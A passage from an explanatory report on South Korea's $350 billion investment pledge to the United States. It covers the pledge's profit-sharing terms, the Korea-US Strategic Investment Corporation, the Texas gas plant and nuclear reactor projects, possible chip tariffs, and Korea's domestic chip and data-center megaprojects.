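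In a hypothetical example, Korea puts $1 billion into a project with a 20-year life at 5 percent interest. Each country's target for the first year is $100 million, made up of $50 million of interest and $50 million of principal. If the project pays out $300 million that year, each country gets its $100 million, and the remaining $100 million is split $90 million to the United States and $10 million to Korea. If the project pays out only $120 million, each country gets $60 million and its $40 million shortfall carries over. Korea can therefore recover its principal slowly even from a very profitable project, while the United States takes most of the profit above the targets from the start.

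### The other promises of 2025

The joint fact sheet also mentions $150 billion of direct investment in the United States that Korean companies had announced in August 2025 for Trump's term. This is separate from the $150 billion for shipbuilding. Adding it to the $350 billion pledge gives $500 billion. The two governments promised only their "best efforts" to facilitate the private investments, and the companies can change their plans without breaking an agreement between the two countries.

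Korea also agreed to large purchases. Korean Air agreed to buy 103 Boeing aircraft for $36.2 billion, the largest item in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Brings Home More Billion Dollar Deals* (2025). The Korean government committed to buying $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030 and planned $33 billion of support for US forces in Korea. The fact sheet lists these purchases separately from the investments. In July 2026, when American buyers placed orders with Korean suppliers, officials distinguished less clearly between purchases and investments.

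### Korea's law and the threat of new tariffs

Korea needed a law to raise the money, and its political parties disagreed over whether the National Assembly also had to ratify the MOU. On 26 January 2026 Trump complained about the delay and threatened Korea with 25 percent tariffs.

The US Supreme Court then ruled that the president could not impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The ruling removed the legal basis for the general 15 percent tariff, and with it part of what Korea had obtained in return for its pledge. But tariffs on particular industries, including cars, rest on another law, Section 232, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. KEI reported in early March that the Trump administration was already using other laws to bring back broader tariffs.

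The National Assembly still passed the special act on 12 March, according to KEI's *The $350 Billion MOU Moves Forward After South Korea Passes Investment Act* (2026). The Korean government could have used the ruling as a reason to reopen the deal, but probably held back mainly because of the car tariff. Korea's carmakers would have risked a return to 25 percent whatever the court decided about the general tariff.

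The act created the Korea-US Strategic Investment Corporation, which opened on 18 June, according to CNA's *South Korea launches company to manage US$350 billion US investment pledge* (2026). 김 reported in *정부, 내년 한미전략투자공사에 9000억 출자…자본금 2조 채운다* (2026) that the state planned to give it 1.1 trillion won of capital in 2026 and 0.9 trillion in 2027. The total is about $1.5 billion, less than 1 percent of the $200 billion. The corporation has to get nearly all its money elsewhere, mainly from assets that the central bank and the government's foreign exchange fund entrust to it, and from state-guaranteed bonds. By late November it was preparing to open a Washington branch, Edaily reported.

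### The first three projects

Kim Jung-kwan was in Washington for talks on the first project the same week Lee hosted the San Francisco summit. He expected an announcement in late August or September, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US expected to unveil 1st investment project as early as August* (2026). *Korea's 1st US investment project stalled over unclear terms* (Nam, 2026) reported that disputes over ownership and over who would pay for cost increases then delayed the project. On 30 September the two governments announced three energy projects (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Korea and the United States Announce Historic Strategic Investment Projects*, 2026).

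| Project | Plan | Cost | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Gas power plant of about 6.5 GW for data centers in Encinal, Texas | $22.3 billion | Approved; Korea has paid $2.4 billion |
| Power | Eight large nuclear reactors | Up to $120 billion | Nonbinding framework; no sites chosen |
| North | Gas pipeline of 1,300 kilometers and an export terminal in Alaska | Not settled | Under review |

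Korea sent the $2.4 billion on 1 October. The corporation's president, Park Jong-won, called it the first payment (서, 2026, *한미전략투자공사 "10월 1일 첫 투자금 24억달러 송금"*). It is 1.2 percent of the $200 billion and about a ninth of the cost of the Texas plant. Korea had been ready to pay in late September but was waiting for the American announcement, according to 손 (2026, *대미투자 첫 24억弗 송금…韓은 일정대로, 美 발표가 늦었다*).

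The Korean text of the MOU appeared to require Korea to pay once 45 business days had passed after the president selected a project. Finance minister Lee Hyoung-il told the National Assembly that this was an error and that Korea has to pay within 45 business days.

The Texas plant is closely connected to AI. 안 (2026), in *[대미 투자]'AI 전력' 골든타임 잡은 美…韓은 지재권 족쇄 풀고 K-원전 르네상스 주도*, argued that the United States was using Korean money and construction skills to deal with a power shortage caused by AI. Data centers next to the plant would pay a fixed charge for its capacity and buy their own fuel, under contracts due in 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects*. About 2 GW should start operating in 2029 and the whole plant in 2032.

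Korea is providing all of the money, but no buyer had signed for the electricity when the government presented the plan to lawmakers. Some lawmakers objected, as Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's first US investment hinges on long-term power buyers*. Korea therefore made its first payment before it knew who would buy the power. However, it seems to have negotiated a larger ownership share than the MOU provided. The MOU gives the United States ownership of the project companies, according to KEI, but Lee (2026), in *Korea selects Texas power plant as 1st US investment project*, reported that the two countries would own the Texas project equally.

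The Korean government expects the plant to generate $43.3 billion to $45.4 billion over 20 years, enough to recover the investment with interest. The estimate makes more sense as Korea's share alone, because if it covered both countries, Korea's half would be about $22 billion, enough to cover the principal but almost no interest. Kim Jung-kwan's own arithmetic also supports this reading. He told reporters to multiply 6.5 GW by "$70 or $80", presumably per megawatt-hour. A plant running all year at those prices would take in $4 billion to $4.5 billion a year, or $80 billion to $90 billion over 20 years, and half of that is roughly the official figure. But a real plant stops for maintenance and has costs, so the estimate looks optimistic on either reading.

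The reactors affect the total most. The plan is for six of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactors and two of Korea's APR1400s, at about $100 billion plus $20 billion in reserve. The Commerce Department outlined this as a $120 billion framework, according to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026). If Korea paid for all of it, the reactors and the Texas plant would use $142 billion of the $200 billion and take more than seven years to fund at the maximum rate.

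Trump described the eight reactors as already part of the package. Kim Jung-kwan said the framework only sets broad terms and each project still needs a decision, and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Korean government is negotiating to fund Westinghouse nuclear plants in the U.S* (2026) called the framework non-binding. Korea could pay up to $10 billion by the end of 2026 for equipment that takes a long time to make, but it needs legal approval first. Korean companies would also buy 5 to 10 percent of Westinghouse, after Korea reportedly asked for about 20 percent.

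The corporation has asked for a state guarantee on up to $7 billion of bonds for 2027, about a third of the $20 billion yearly limit. The National Assembly has to approve the guarantee. Unless the corporation gets a lot more money from the foreign exchange reserves, it will probably pay well below the limit that year.

### US tariffs on chips

A tariff on Korean memory chips would matter far more to the July deals than the tariff on cars. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, posted after the Gyeongju meeting that chip tariffs were not part of the agreement. Kim Yong-beom replied that the joint fact sheet would protect Korea from being treated worse than Taiwan, its main competitor.

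The published wording is weaker than that and does not name Taiwan. The United States "intends" to give Korea terms no less favorable than those it may offer in a future agreement covering at least as much chip trade as Korea's, and it decides which agreements qualify. It promised a 15 percent rate for cars but set no rate for chips, so Korea could get equal treatment and still face a high chip tariff.

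How much a chip tariff would cost Samsung and SK hynix depends on the route their chips take to the United States and the form in which they arrive. Because TSMC packages many accelerators in Taiwan, much of the HBM sold to American companies probably goes there first and reaches the United States inside a finished processor or server. The tariff on Taiwanese products could then matter more for HBM than the tariff on Korean ones. Server DRAM and SSDs shipped directly to American data centers would be more exposed to the Korean tariff.

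The importer initially pays any tariff. At a hypothetical rate of 15 percent, $10 billion of memory would cost the buyer another $1.5 billion. During a shortage, the buyer would probably have to pay this because its other suppliers are sold out too. By 2029 or 2030, when memory may be easier to find, the buyer could demand a lower price. A long-term agreement might specify who bears the cost, but neither Samsung nor SK hynix has published such terms.

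The United States could also use tariffs to encourage chipmakers to build plants in the country, by offering lower rates to those that manufacture there. Semiconductors are among the industries the $200 billion may go to. Samsung is already equipping its plant in Texas. SK hynix is building only a packaging plant, in Indiana, so it would have more to lose if tariff relief depended on making chips in the United States, not just packaging them.

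### The three megaprojects

Korea's plans at home are much larger than the pledge. Lee's government put the three megaprojects at more than 4,000 trillion won, or about $2.8 trillion at the presidential office's July exchange rate. The only widely reported figures for parts of that total are 800 trillion won for chip plants in the southwest and 550 trillion won for AI data centers by 2029, which together make up about a third of it. The rest must be for chip plants elsewhere, physical AI and data centers after 2029.

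Samsung and SK hynix will each build two plants in the southwest, according to the Associated Press report *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (Kim, 2026). Samsung chose the city of Gwangju. The government wants to spread the chip industry beyond the Seoul area. The southwest is poorer than the rest of the country and is a stronghold of Lee's party. Under the same plan, the central Chungcheong region would specialize in chip packaging, and the southeast would make more components and materials.

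Companies are supposed to provide nearly all of the 4,000 trillion won. The state pledged 30 trillion won over 15 years, according to *Seoul Bets Big*, a briefing by the American law firm Foley & Lardner. That is less than 1 percent of the total. The government also promised faster permits and more electricity and water. Opposition leader Jang Dong-hyeok called the choice of the southwest "arm-twisting". Foley & Lardner warned that a later government could try to renegotiate commitments made alongside the current one. Officials dismissed doubts about power and water, pointing to the region's renewable energy.

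At SK Telecom's estimate of 70 trillion won per gigawatt, the 550 trillion won for data centers would pay for almost 8 GW. The summit projects that have both a size and a date total only 0.3 GW, worth about 21 trillion won. Ramage also mentioned a 0.25 GW data center planned by the retail group Shinsegae and the American company Reflection AI, which would add around 18 trillion won. SK Telecom's main 5 GW program will not start to open until 2029, so Korea looks likely to miss the 2029 target by a wide margin.

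### Whether the July orders justify the new plants

The Korean government argues that foreign customers have now promised to buy what the new plants will make. Chey Tae-won said in June that SK hynix needed to expand significantly to keep up with world demand. Five years of advance orders should reduce the risk of opening plants just as prices fall.

But the southwest plants would probably open too late to fill the July orders, which run for about five years, to 2030 or 2031. The companies gave no completion dates for the plants, and Foley & Lardner put the target in the mid-2030s, brought forward from the 2040s. Chey said SK hynix took nine years to establish its main site near Seoul. At that pace, chips from the southwest would arrive around 2035. SK hynix would fill the July orders from its plants in Cheongju and Yongin, and Samsung mostly from plants it already has.

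The orders can still help pay for the plants in the southwest. If all four cost the same, each needs about 200 trillion won, and SK hynix's two would take 400 trillion. SK hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, about five quarters of profit before tax would cover both plants. At its 2025 net profit of 42.9 trillion won, it would need more than nine years. The plan is affordable if memory stays expensive but would otherwise be a heavy burden, so the price terms in SK hynix's long-term agreements matter more here than the $750 billion total.

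Both companies can also delay buying equipment until they see demand, as SK hynix is doing with its nearer projects. SK hynix is discussing longer agreements with customers, and if these run well into the 2030s, they would be much better evidence of demand for the southwest projects than anything announced in July.

### The three packages side by side

| | 2025 pledge | July 2026 deals | Three megaprojects |
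|---|---|---|---|
| Announced sum | $350 billion | $950 billion for chips; $10 billion for Naver | More than 4,000 trillion won (about $2.8 trillion) |
| Parties | Korean and US governments, with Korean companies and banks for shipbuilding | Korean companies and mostly American ones | Korean government and companies, mainly Samsung and SK |
| Direction of the money | Korea to the United States | Mainly the United States to Korea, with Korean payments to Nvidia for equipment | Mostly within Korea, with payments abroad for GPUs |
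| Place of the assets | United States | Mainly Korea | Korea |
| Period | Projects chosen by January 2029; cash payments over at least ten years | About five years | Data centers by 2029; southwest chip plants around the mid-2030s |
| Legal basis | Nonbinding MOU and a Korean law | Letters of intent and MOUs, with some contracts | Company plans with state support |

The $350 billion pledge is the smallest of the three but has the most backing: a law, a state corporation, committees in both countries and a tariff threat. It has also led to a payment. The July chip deals have none of this, but the buyers have a commercial reason to carry them out, whereas Korea has little commercial reason to carry out the pledge.

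Adding the three sums together would count some projects twice. The summit's data centers are largely the ones Korea had included in the megaprojects a month earlier. And if SK hynix uses money from Nvidia to build a plant, that money would be counted as an order in the July deals and again as investment in the megaprojects.

### Whether any July deal counts toward the $350 billion

None of the July deals qualifies under the terms of the pledge. For a project to count toward the $200 billion part, the US investment committee must recommend it, the president must approve it, and Korean money must then fund it. Nvidia's purchases of memory from SK hynix involve none of these steps. SK Telecom's purchases from Nvidia send Korean money to an American company, but the machines will be in Korea.

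The governments have publicly treated the pledge and the July deals as separate. Kim Yong-beom, who also negotiated the pledge, described the July chip deals as orders, not investment. The September announcement presented the three energy projects as carrying out the 2025 trade deal and listed none of the July deals among them. Kim Jung-kwan told lawmakers that month that Korea's strategic investment would not exceed $200 billion.

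Two of the smaller July agreements come closer to fitting Korea's earlier pledges to the United States. The National Pension Service may put money into American venture capital funds, which would be Korean investment in the United States, but it has not announced an amount, and it does not need a decision from Trump to invest. Hyundai builds its cars for Waymo in Georgia, so its spending there could fit the $150 billion of private investment that Korean companies promised in August 2025. But Hyundai and Waymo started that partnership in 2024, and the July briefing included no new sum for it.

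American promises to Korea, such as Amazon's data centers and Nvidia's 260,000 GPUs, don't reduce what Korea owes either, because the pledge has no rule for offsetting one country's investment against the other's.

### Competition for the same money and capacity

Korea has promised to invest heavily in the United States and at home during the same years, and the plans could compete, most obviously for dollars. If Korea can raise only $15 billion to $20 billion a year without destabilizing the won, the US pledge could use all of it. The data centers at home also need dollars, since their builders have to buy most of the GPUs from Nvidia. The 5 GW discussed at the summit would cost around $250 billion, much of it for imported equipment.

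The counterargument is that chip exports bring in far more dollars than the pledge takes out. The headline figure averages $190 billion a year, more than nine times the pledge's $20 billion yearly limit. Even a fifth of that, $38 billion, would be almost twice the limit. Kim Yong-beom made a similar argument in 2025, when he called $20 billion a year manageable in combination with foreign currency profits. This is convincing as long as memory prices stay high, but a fall would reduce export income while the government still had payments to make in Texas. The export dollars also belong to Samsung and SK hynix, and they support the won only if the companies convert them to won instead of keeping them or spending them abroad.

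Competition for capital in won is less serious, because the pledge draws on foreign exchange reserves and state-guaranteed bonds, while Samsung and SK hynix can pay for plants from their profits. SK Telecom is in a weaker position because it needs lenders and partners for nearly everything it plans. Korean banks will also be asked to support the $150 billion for shipbuilding, and their loans and guarantees to shipyards will leave them somewhat less room to lend to data centers.

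Skilled workers and equipment may be harder to find than money. Korea's state nuclear company is supposed to help build reactors in the United States while Korea needs more electricity for its own data centers. Kim Jung-kwan sees the American projects as a way for Korean companies to enter a large market and then sell to other countries. That could persuade suppliers to expand, which would help Korea too. But under the MOU Korea can only recommend Korean suppliers, and KEI warned that Korean funding for a project does not guarantee them any of the work.

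The Texas plant could also take customers from SK Telecom. The company's expansion plan depends partly on a shortage of data centers in the United States, and Korea is now paying for a plant that would supply 6.5 GW to data centers there. Only about 2 GW of that is due by 2030, so the effect on SK Telecom's first projects should be small. The plant is good news for SK hynix, because the data centers in Texas will need memory whatever their source of electricity.
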